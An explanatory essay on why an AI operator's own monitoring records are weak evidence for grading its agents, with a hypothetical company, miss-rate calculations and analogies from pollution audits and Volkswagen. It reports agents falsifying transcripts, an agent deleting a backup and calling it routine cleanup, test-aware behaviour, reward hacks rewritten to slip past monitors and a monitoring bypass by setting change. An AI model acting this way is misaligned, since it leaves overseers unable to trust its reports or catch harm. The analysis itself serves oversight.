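# Why an AI operator's own monitoring data may not be trusted to grade its own systems

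## What it means to grade a system from the operator's own records

Monitoring data are an organisation's records of what its AI systems do: the instructions they receive, the commands they run, the files they change and the alarms they set off. They matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks through software tools with little human supervision. Nobody watches each action as it happens, so anyone who later wants to know whether an agent behaved safely has to rely on the records. The organisation that runs the agent usually decides what to record, and often also judges whether the agent behaved safely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework" and think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given how the practice has gone in other industries.

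An invented company, Calder, runs a few thousand AI agents that maintain its customers' databases. At the end of September, it publishes a one-sentence statement that its agents caused no serious incident last quarter. A hospital that keeps its patient files with Calder must decide whether to renew its contract, based mostly on that statement. Calder itself recorded the agents' activity, kept the recordings, chose which ones to examine and judged them.

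Calder is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system being judged and controls the machines it runs on. (An operator may also be the developer that built the system.) Its trust domain is the set of machines, accounts and people that it controls and can therefore change without anyone else's consent. This includes servers that Calder rents from a cloud company, since Calder's administrators can delete files there without asking. The assessor is the person or body that judges the system, in this case Calder's own safety team. The published sentence is a favourable report, meaning one that finds either no problem or one too small to require the operator to act.

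### From an event to a published verdict

The evidence chain consists of the seven steps between an event and the public reading about it. Suppose that in early August one of Calder's agents, told to free some disk space, deletes the hospital's only backup.

1. Generation. The agent deletes the backup and writes in its closing summary that it removed unused files. The event has left two traces, a change on a disk and a sentence that the agent composed about itself.
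2. Capture. Calder's logging software records each command that an agent issues. This agent put the deletion inside a script, so the software records only that a script ran.
3. Storage. The log entry goes into a transcript, the stored record of one AI run: its instructions, reasoning, actions and the results returned to it. Calder keeps full transcripts for thirty days and after that only the summaries.
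4. Selection. For the quarterly review, staff pull every run that the monitor flagged and a few hundred others at random. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads activity and flags what looks harmful. Calder's monitor did not flag a cleaning script in a cleaning job.
5. Analysis. Say the run turns up in the random sample anyway. The analyst has only the summary left, reads "removed unused files" and marks the run as routine maintenance.
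6. Verdict. Or say the analyst does find out about the backup. Calder counts an incident as serious only if a customer lost service, and the hospital happened not to need its backup that quarter.
7. Publication. The safety team's internal report lists the deletion among fourteen minor events. Calder's lawyers release the one sentence and keep the list.

Nobody at Calder has lied, but the deletion could be left out at almost any step, and a single omission is enough. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, that the risk is greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. Calder's workflow both generates and selects that evidence.

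### Four questions about the records

Someone who reports that a company's data "check out" may mean any of four things: that nobody altered or invented the records, that the records cover all the activity being judged, that the analyst read them correctly, or that the analyst's conclusion reached the public unchanged. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

The first question is whether the records have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or invented any of them. Engineers have good tools for this. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect a later change to any entry. An outside witness, a party the operator does not control, can keep a fingerprint of the log (a short code computed from its contents) so that the operator cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. Attestation is a signed statement by a hardware component about which code was running when the machine made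 a record. It guards against records invented before they reached the log.

Completeness means that the records cover all the activity on which the assessor gives a verdict. It is separate from integrity, but easy to overlook, perhaps because the tools for integrity are good. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the example of a company that took fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public addresses. Its instrument stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned exactly the maximum. The fingerprint of a cut-off page is correct and can be signed, witnessed and attested, but it is evidence only about the first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to declare whether the observation finished, what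 population it came from, and what the collector left out and why. Without these declarations, they would allow no conclusion beyond the part observed.

AI companies have coverage gaps too. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had disclosed such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Even a fully accurate count of blocked requests for those months would have provided no information about those exchanges.

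On the third question, whether the analyst read the records correctly, the records often lack the information needed to support the analyst's conclusion. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two agents in one firm. One may read confidential papers about a coming deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. The log lists a read and a send, each with permission. However well protected the log is, nobody can tell from it whether the secret reached the trading desk, because it contains neither a label marking the papers as confidential nor a link showing that the message drew on them. Janssen argues that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events only if it holds both the label and the link. He adds that even a record with both may be incomplete, curated or produced in bad faith. His argument rests on constructed cases.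 He has planned a test in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions from poorer and richer records, but has not yet reported results.

A more everyday misreading concerns software tests. An AI coding agent repairs a flaw and writes its own tests for the repair, and the tests pass. As Dykstra points out, a passing test is evidence about the behaviour it exercises. A reviewer who concludes that the flaw is gone goes beyond that evidence.

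Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, and that readers of public accounts can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Reviewers can make such changes visible. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR advised readers to use the first, and an appendix sets out the differences.

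### The company and the AI system

Two parties inside Calder's trust domain could distort the evidence, for different reasons. One is the company, which has a contract to renew. Brundage and colleagues describe this conflict at AI developers, which pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They note that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. The company could distort the evidence without forging a log, simply by choosing a convenient definition of "serious".

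The other party is the AI system. Calder's agents work on machines that may also hold the logs, and an agent with permission to write there could edit the record of its own run. In 2026, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

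A defence against tampering by one of these parties may not stop the other. If Calder moves its logs to a server where the agents cannot write, the agents can no longer change them, but Calder's administrators still can. Ghanem and Al-Bander's ranking of evidence reflects this distinction. An agent's own account is not protected against tampering by anyone, and an ordinary log held by the provider is protected only against the agent. Signatures and an outside witness are needed to keep the operator or the provider from rewriting entries unnoticed. A company can also publish a false verdict in good faith because its agents misled it.

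### Access, collection and judgement

Bringing in an outsider helps, but "independent" can refer to access, collection or judgement. Access is independent if the assessor can reach systems, records and staff without the operator picking each item. Collection is independent if somebody outside the operator's control captures the records. Judgement is independent if whoever decides what the records show has no stake in the answer and does not report to anyone who has.

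METR assessed Anthropic's risk report but did not collect the data behind it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR could dispute Anthropic's interpretation of the measurements. Outside investigators had closer access at OpenAI, where they worked on the premises and read over a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI supplied those transcripts, and METR states that OpenAI also set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information from the published account.

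An operator can also let outsiders collect the evidence but keep the judgement for itself. Calder could pay an outside firm to record everything its agents do and then grade the recordings itself. It could also take in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems and staff, and still leave the verdict to its own safety team. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise distinguish how much an auditor sees, who controls the auditor, and whether anyone could have fabricated what the auditor sees. On their scale, an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets the lowest grade if the evidence is the agent's own account.

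Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any work that verifies a specific claim or evaluates a system's properties. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination that a qualified party conducts to give others assurance. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, outsiders rely more on information from the company. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

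### Where operators' data carry the verdict now

The most familiar case is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that its own earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend.

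Companies' risk reports draw on monitoring of their own internal use of their models. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 lists, among the company's main claims, a finding of "no evidence" based partly on monitoring of internal and external pilot use. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on monitoring the use of its coding agent and on the basis for trusting its automated monitoring tools, so the company vouches for both the tools and their results. Safety cases can depend on the operator's records in the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the premises of that argument are the operator's measurements, the argument is no more independent than those measurements.

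All this is reason to doubt an operator's data, but it does not show that the data are false, and operators have real advantages in assessing their own systems. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, says that self-assessment has better access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was more mature at the time than independent evaluation. NTIA also took seriously industry's worry that firms would examine themselves less rigorously if they had to publish the results. It still thought self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because entities may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider.

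Operators sometimes publish findings against their own interest. Anthropic disclosed the eleven months without filters, and in the same report, according to The Next Web, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. A September 2026 Anthropic system card cites increased uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. Outsiders still cannot count the problems that never reached publication. How much weight a favourable report deserves therefore depends on how likely the operator would have been to issue the same report if there had been a problem.

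At a minimum, an operator can state the dependence openly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who calls something "verified" also state who checked it, what evidence the checkers used, how separate they were from the system that acted, and when they stopped looking. Calder's sentence would then read something like "Calder's own staff, working from summaries that its agents wrote and from the runs its monitor flagged, found no event in which a customer lost service." The hospital would at least know to ask about its backup.

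## How much a favourable report proves when the operator controls the data

If Calder would have published its sentence even after a serious incident, the hospital learns nothing from it, even if it is true. If Calder would certainly have published something else after such an incident, the sentence proves that none occurred. For cases in between, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the sentence should reassure the hospital.

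Call a favourable report "clean" for short. The hospital wants the chance that there was a serious problem, given a clean report:

P(problem | clean) = [P(clean | problem) × P(problem)] ÷ [P(clean | problem) × P(problem) + P(clean | no problem) × P(no problem)]

The vertical bar means "given". Imagine a thousand operators, and suppose the hospital starts from a 20% chance of a serious problem, so that 200 operators have had one and 800 have not. Reviews sometimes raise false alarms, so suppose 95% of the 800 operators without a problem, or 760, publish a clean report. If only 20% of the 200 operators with a problem also publish one, 40 of the 800 clean reports hide a problem, and a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 20% to 5%. If 80% of them publish one, 160 of the 920 clean reports hide a problem, and the chance falls only to about 17%, so a clean report gives the hospital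 little reason to renew a contract.

The two cases differ in the miss rate, the chance that an operator with a serious problem still publishes a clean report. The table gives the result for other miss rates, and for a more suspicious hospital that starts from 50%.

| Miss rate | Chance of a problem after a clean report, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% |
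| 50% | 12% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 20% | 50% |

A miss rate of 80% can result from ordinary failures in reporting, without fraud. Seven steps lie between an event and a published verdict. If a real problem has a four-in-five chance of surviving each step, and the steps fail independently, it reaches the public only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). To reduce the miss rate to 20%, each step would have to let the problem through about 97% of the time.

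A run of clean reports also proves little more than a single one if the monitoring misses a problem for the same reason each time. Suppose a problem, if there is one, lasts all year, and each quarterly report has an 80% chance of missing it. Four clean quarters would bring the hospital's 20% down to about 11% if each quarter gave an independent chance of discovery. But Calder's logging software misses a deletion inside a script for the same reason every quarter, so the chances are not independent.

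### Why an admission keeps most of its weight

Withholding unfavourable reports can make them rarer without making them less credible. Among the operators with a miss rate of 20%, 160 of the 200 troubled ones report a problem, and 40 of the 800 sound ones report one by mistake. An unfavourable report is therefore right 160 times out of 200, or 80% of the time. If the operators' lawyers hold back three out of every four unfavourable reports, whether true or false, 40 true ones and 10 false ones remain, so an unfavourable report is still right 80% of the time. The clean reports, however, become nearly worthless, because 160 out of 950 now come from troubled operators, which is close to the 200 in 1,000 among all operators.

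The result would change if lawyers withheld only the true findings and released every false alarm. An admission would then be right half the time. A company seems unlikely to do that, because it has good reason to check an embarrassing finding and drop it if it is wrong.

But some bad news benefits the company that publishes it. A developer that warns its model is dangerously capable is also advertising the model's abilities, and an operator may be glad to blame a failure on a supplier. Such findings deserve no special trust. An admission can also be incomplete. Calder's internal list of fourteen minor events is good evidence that at least fourteen occurred, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

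### Factory auditors in Gujarat

No one seems to have measured the miss rate for AI operators. Researchers have been able to estimate something close to it for polluters, because two parties can measure the same chimney.

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant hires and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the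 readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings agreed with the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also ordered surprise back-checks at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported only 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up dust readings to show plants as narrowly compliant. Plants under the old arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the cost of taking and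 analysing the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings met the limits, while auditors reported about 85% as meeting them. This gap of 29 percentage points shrank by about four-fifths under the new arrangement. By a rough calculation from these averages, auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that were really over the limit under the old arrangement, and at least 14% under the new one. These are minimums because any readings within the limit that auditors reported as over it would hide some of the false passes. If the hospital used these miss rates in its own calculation, a clean report would lower its 20% to about 15% with the old rate and about 4% with the new one.

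Better auditors do not explain the difference. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it the plant. Plants also responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

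The reform changed the auditor's incentives in capturing the data, analysing it and reaching a verdict, and the back-checks had somebody else capture data a second time. The plant still controlled how the data was generated. Under both arrangements, plants knew the audit date in advance and could run their filters harder that day.

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, since an assessor who needs the operator's next contract is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor. But the experiment tested several changes together, and Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change mattered. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much without the checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting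 more accurately. An AI company that changed only how it pays its assessors therefore could not cite the experiment as evidence that the change works.

Collecting the data independently is the harder part to copy. A Gujarat auditor draws a sample from the chimney, whereas an AI assessor usually reads transcripts that the operator supplies. The factory will burn coal again next week, so a second team can take another reading. Calder's agent deleted the backup only once, and nobody can observe that deletion again. A real back-check would need a record that someone other than Calder captured at the time.

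### Automatic monitors in China

One way to stop people distorting readings is to automate the monitoring, as China began to do for city air in 2014, replacing reports by local officials. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, a class of fine airborne particles, just before and just after each city's switch. According to the American Economic Association, the researchers used news reports to find the exact dates for 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. There was no reason for the air to get worse in each city on the day its monitors changed, so the jump is a good estimate of how much the old figures had understated pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had been relying on the lower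 numbers.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in the working-paper version of the same study, found that cities with dirtier air had under-reported their pollution by more. A reader who knew only the average error would have corrected the dirtiest cities' figures by too little.

The reform changed the capture step. Automation helped in China because officials with a stake in the readings no longer took them. Software also writes Calder's logs, but this doesn't solve the problem because Calder controls the logging entirely. Some doubt about Chinese data also remained after the switch. Turiel and Kaufmann, in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly readings from government stations with those from monitors controlled by the US embassy in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. In four of the five, they found evidence that local stations underreported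 pollution when it was high.

Chinese coal power plants come closer to the AI case, because the plant itself runs the automatic monitor. In July 2014 the government halved the plants' sulphur dioxide limit in most regions, from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, and cut it to 50 in the most polluted and populous "key" regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' hourly readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. Because a satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in the area, the study used 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

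Outside the key regions, the plants' own monitors showed a fall of about 33% after the deadline and the satellite a fall of about 21%. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, the two figures came out almost the same, at 27%. In the key regions, the plants' monitors showed a fall of 51% and the satellite showed no fall at all. (These are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls; 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

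One explanation is that plants falsified their readings. Another is that they moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, so the readings could have been accurate but incomplete. Karplus and colleagues could not distinguish between the two, but they checked several innocent explanations, such as rising emissions from neighbouring factories, and found no support for them. They also found that plants sometimes reported that their pollution controls were not working properly, and readings then went missing for an average of 19 days. In key regions after the deadline, reported compliance improved substantially once the readings resumed, but it changed little elsewhere.

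The comparison replaced the plant's own data capture with an outside one and changed nothing else. The main lesson for AI is that the miss rate evidently isn't fixed for a given instrument or company. The same kind of monitor gave believable readings where the limit was easy to meet and doubtful ones where it was hard. A hospital that found Calder's reports on small matters accurate would still not know how Calder reports an event that could lose Calder the contract. The key regions also show why admissions carry weight. Plants there reported failing to meet the new limit about half the time, and there is little reason to doubt those reports.

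AI has no equivalent of a satellite that provides measurements independent of the operator. Some of an agent's actions leave traces beyond the operator's control, such as in the records of a customer whose backup has disappeared or of a website the agent contacted, and those traces can provide an independent check. But much of what agents do inside a company leaves no trace anywhere else.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

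In the Volkswagen case, the cars passed even though the regulator used its own laboratory and instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of three diesel cars in California. Two of them had also gone through the standard test cycle at the California regulator's laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about half the legal limit or less. On the road, measured with portable instruments, one of these two cars emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the other 5 to 20 times. The engines were warm during the road tests, which should have lowered emissions. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads.

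Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software recognised a test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These clues matched the official test procedure, which was public. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, put the number of affected cars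 at nearly half a million.

Volkswagen had interfered at the first step of the chain, generation. Even if the data were then captured, stored, analysed and judged honestly, the result was useless, because the laboratory test's miss rate for these dirty cars was close to 100%. A pass should not have changed a buyer's opinion of them.

The road tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure had a different purpose. CAFEE (2019), a timeline from the university centre that ran them, records that the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned them to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly. The team tested the cars in spring 2013 and reported in May 2014. Volkswagen engineers admitted the software to the California regulator in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. By then European officials were already working to add real driving to their approval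 tests. The council's wider study, ICCT (2014), notes that almost all of its European data came from members of the group preparing that change.

For AI, this is perhaps the most worrying of the field cases. A developer can tune a model to do well on known safety tests, and a model that can tell a test from real work could behave better during the test without any engineer having planned it. Independent testers with excellent instruments would then report accurately on behaviour that does not occur in use. The remedy for cars was to measure them in ordinary driving, which a university team could do with three cars and portable equipment. But an AI agent's ordinary work takes place on the operator's machines, so the operator holds the records an outsider would need. An assessor can try to get around this by planting test events in that work, but the method depends on the agent not recognising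 them.

### The case for leaving the data with the operator

None of these studies shows that operators' data are worthless, and there are good reasons for operators to keep doing most of the collection and much of the analysis.

The operator's most obvious advantage is its closeness to the system. Calder's engineers know which folders a cleaning job normally touches, so they can see that a change to the backup folder is odd. An outsider with the same transcript may miss it. Similarly, a Gujarat auditor spends about one day at a plant in each of three seasons, while the plant's staff are there all year. NTIA says internal evaluation tends to improve how a company manages its risks, although the effect depends on how the company shares the results internally and how much its managers care. It expects self-assessments to be the usual starting point for independent ones.

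The operator can also check more runs than outside investigators can, because it can put a monitor on every run. The outside investigators at OpenAI read over a thousand transcripts, but if one run in ten thousand goes badly wrong, a random sample of a thousand will contain no bad runs about 90% of the time.

Sharing the data also creates a security risk, because Calder's transcripts contain the hospital's patient files and someone could steal any copy that leaves the building. A commenter whom NTIA cites accepts that internal evaluation is necessary where a company cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In return, the commenter asks AI companies to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one.

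These arguments are sound, but they cover only finding problems, and the miss rate also depends on telling the public about them. Suppose, using invented figures, that Calder would find 95% of serious problems and publish half of those. About 48% of problems would reach the public, so the miss rate would be about 52%. An outside assessor who found only 60% but published 95% of those would have a miss rate of 43%, so its clean report would be worth slightly more despite far worse access. If Calder published 80% of what it found, its miss rate would drop to 24% and its report would be clearly better. The operator's report is therefore preferable if readers trust it to publish what it finds; otherwise, they should accept an outside assessor who finds considerably fewer problems but is more open about them.

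The threat of fines, lawsuits and criminal charges deters companies from publishing false statements where lies are likely to be discovered and to bring heavier penalties than the truth. In the Chinese power sector, according to Karplus and colleagues, penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so a plant that exceeded it could save money by lying. Gujarat's rules required auditors to requalify every two years and threatened them with the loss of their licence for an inaccurate report, but the old arrangement still produced the results described above. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* notes that US law required car makers to certify that their vehicles met the standards and prohibited devices like Volkswagen's. The company used them despite the serious legal risk, and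 it was the road tests that raised the alarm.

Liability also applies mainly to false statements. Calder's sentence is true under Calder's definition of "serious", and a lawyer would probably be comfortable with it. A company that fears lawsuits may even look less hard for problems, since it can't be accused of hiding problems it never found.

Reputation is the other usual answer. An operator with hundreds of customers could lose many of them over one exposed lie, which may cost more than any fine. Reputation should work well for failures that customers notice themselves, such as an outage, but it works poorly for those they don't, such as the deletion of a backup nobody needed. It can also reward leniency. Under the old Gujarat arrangement, the plants were the auditors' customers, so an auditor known for being lenient could expect more work. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a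 market with a few large firms have more to lose from bad work, but note that recent American experience suggests this still doesn't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that operators would disclose bad results even if no law or auditor forced them to. Suppose operators' yearly incident counts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each operator can prove its own count for free. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every operator with fewer than 50 incidents gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 75 for those still silent, so the operators between 50 and 75 publish as well. The process repeats until all but the very worst have published, and customers assume that any operator still silent has the worst possible count.

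The unravelling argument is good within its assumptions, the most important of which is that customers can check what an operator discloses. If an operator with 90 incidents can announce 10, customers cannot use published counts to tell careful operators from careless ones. Customers cannot check a report that the operator has graded from its own records, so the argument does not show that such a report is reliable. The argument does give a careful operator a reason to invite outside checks, because it cannot get credit for a low count without them.

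Unravelling also requires customers to know that the silent operator has the information. Suppose half of all operators have no usable records and customers cannot tell which half. In the same example, unravelling then stops early, at about 59 incidents. About four in ten of the operators that know their count have more than 59, and all of these stay silent. Customers treat them as though they had 59 incidents, when their true average is about 79. Calder deletes full transcripts after thirty days, so it can often say truthfully that it does not know, and a bad operator has good reason to keep such a policy.

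An operator may also withhold data to protect its customers' secrets or to keep a security weakness from attackers, and an operator with something to hide can give the same reasons. Customers must also notice that something is missing. A missing result is easy to spot when there is one agreed measure, but AI operators can choose among many and publish the flattering ones. A hospital that reads ten good figures may never think to ask whether others were left out.

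In the Gujarat experiment, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, even though the state could legally close them and cut off their water and electricity for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old arrangement, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file. So a missing audit probably was bad news, as the economists' argument predicts, but that did not force the plants to disclose. Those that did not file usually claimed that the audit requirement did not apply to them, and for some of them that was true.

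## Where bias enters AI monitoring data before grading

An operator can make its record look better even when it reports its results and every entry is true. Suppose Calder's agents ran 10,000 sessions last quarter and did something harmful in 50 of them, a true rate of 0.5%. Calder still has transcripts of 80% of the harmful sessions (40), and its monitor flags 60% of those (24). Calder therefore reports a rate of 0.24%. All 24 incidents happened and the session count is correct, but the reported rate is less than half the true rate.

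Each later step also removes a share of the remaining cases. If Calder's reviewers confirm three-quarters of the 24, and half of the confirmed cases meet the company's definition of an incident, only 9 remain, or 0.09%. Working back from 9 to 50 requires all four percentages, which nobody outside Calder knows.

Comparing one quarter with the next can mislead too. Suppose the agents cause another 50 harmful sessions, but Calder has bought a better monitor that flags 90% of the retained ones. Calder now finds 36, which is 50% more than last quarter, so its systems seem less safe. If it had kept the old monitor and retained only half of the harmful sessions, it would have found 15 and seemed to improve. Customers who judge safety by these counts will penalize the company that invests in monitoring.

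### Logging and retention

Calder first has to decide which activity to log and which logged activity to monitor. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside assessors could work inside AI companies, says that developers often use cheap monitors for most activity and save the strong ones for work they consider risky. If they misjudge which work is risky, the worst sessions may be checked only by a cheap monitor.

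Charnock and colleagues give examples of such gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. That part covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed subagents, the helper agents that take on part of another agent's task. Changing one setting made Claude Code's traffic look as if it came from another program.

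OpenAI reported that its monitoring left less than 0.1% of its internal traffic unmonitored. But the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which the agents attacked Hugging Face, so they did not catch the attack. A coverage percentage counts every session equally, even though a test of hacking skills is far more likely to go badly wrong than a session spent tidying code. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

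Companies also word their coverage claims narrowly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that Anthropic's figures cover only its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI claims to monitor "most" deployment settings. Both statements may be accurate, but a hurried reader could still conclude that the companies monitor nearly everything.

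Some records go missing by accident. According to Charnock and colleagues, investigators in the OpenAI case estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' closed-off environments had reset or their runs had ended early. If runs that go wrong are more likely to crash, harmful sessions are more common in the missing activity than in the surviving transcripts.

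The operator then chooses how long to keep the logs. Calder keeps full transcripts for thirty days, so an end-of-quarter review of July to September has them only for September. Short retention benefits an operator most when problems surface slowly. The hospital, for example, might not look for its backup until the following spring, when the transcripts would be gone.

There are decent reasons to delete transcripts. Calder's contain patient files, and the hospital may well insist on deletion. But a compromise that keeps flagged transcripts for a year and deletes the rest after thirty days destroys the evidence of what the monitor missed, since nobody can later draw a random sample of unflagged sessions and count the harmful ones.

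### What the monitor flags

A monitor typically scores each session for how suspicious it looks, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging one. Suppose Calder's monitor wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 harmless sessions. The safety team gets 199 false alarms and the 24 real cases. The overworked team raises the threshold, which cuts the false alarms to 50 and the real cases caught to 15. Its workload falls by about 70%, and Calder's reported rate falls from 0.24% to 0.15%, even if nobody wanted a lower rate.

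The operator also decides what the monitor can read. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. At those rates, Calder's 40 retained sessions would produce about 21 reported cases without the reasoning and 32 with it.

An operator measures how much a monitor misses by testing it on examples of bad behaviour, so the result depends on the examples. Charnock and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic of the monitoring it uses during training. The examples were known cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and the monitoring reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model that could see the monitor's reasoning repeatedly rewrite the detected cases. About 40% of the cases tested this way fell below the severity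 threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, and it may be right. But a company that published only the 90% figure would not be telling readers how well the monitor detects an agent that is trying to evade it.

### Which flags reach a human

Large developers' monitors flag far more transcripts than their staff can read. Pistillo and colleagues combined figures from two Anthropic documents and found that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people review them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, they must process roughly 50 to 100 million a week.

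Reviewing one flag in 2,000 could be reasonable if most flags are false alarms or duplicates and the filters remove only those. But Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. Charnock and colleagues add that the company occasionally changes its filters without checking how many real problems the new version discards.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, looked at what companies disclose about this process. An offline monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop the action. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

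Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass the later filters and reach a person. The second rate could be much lower. If a monitor flagged 80% of the attacks and the filters then removed half of those, a person would see only 40%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of how much the monitor catches if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If Calder's staff noticed 10 of the 50 harmful sessions and the monitor flagged all 10 of those, it might have caught the other 40 or none of them. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what the company has published.

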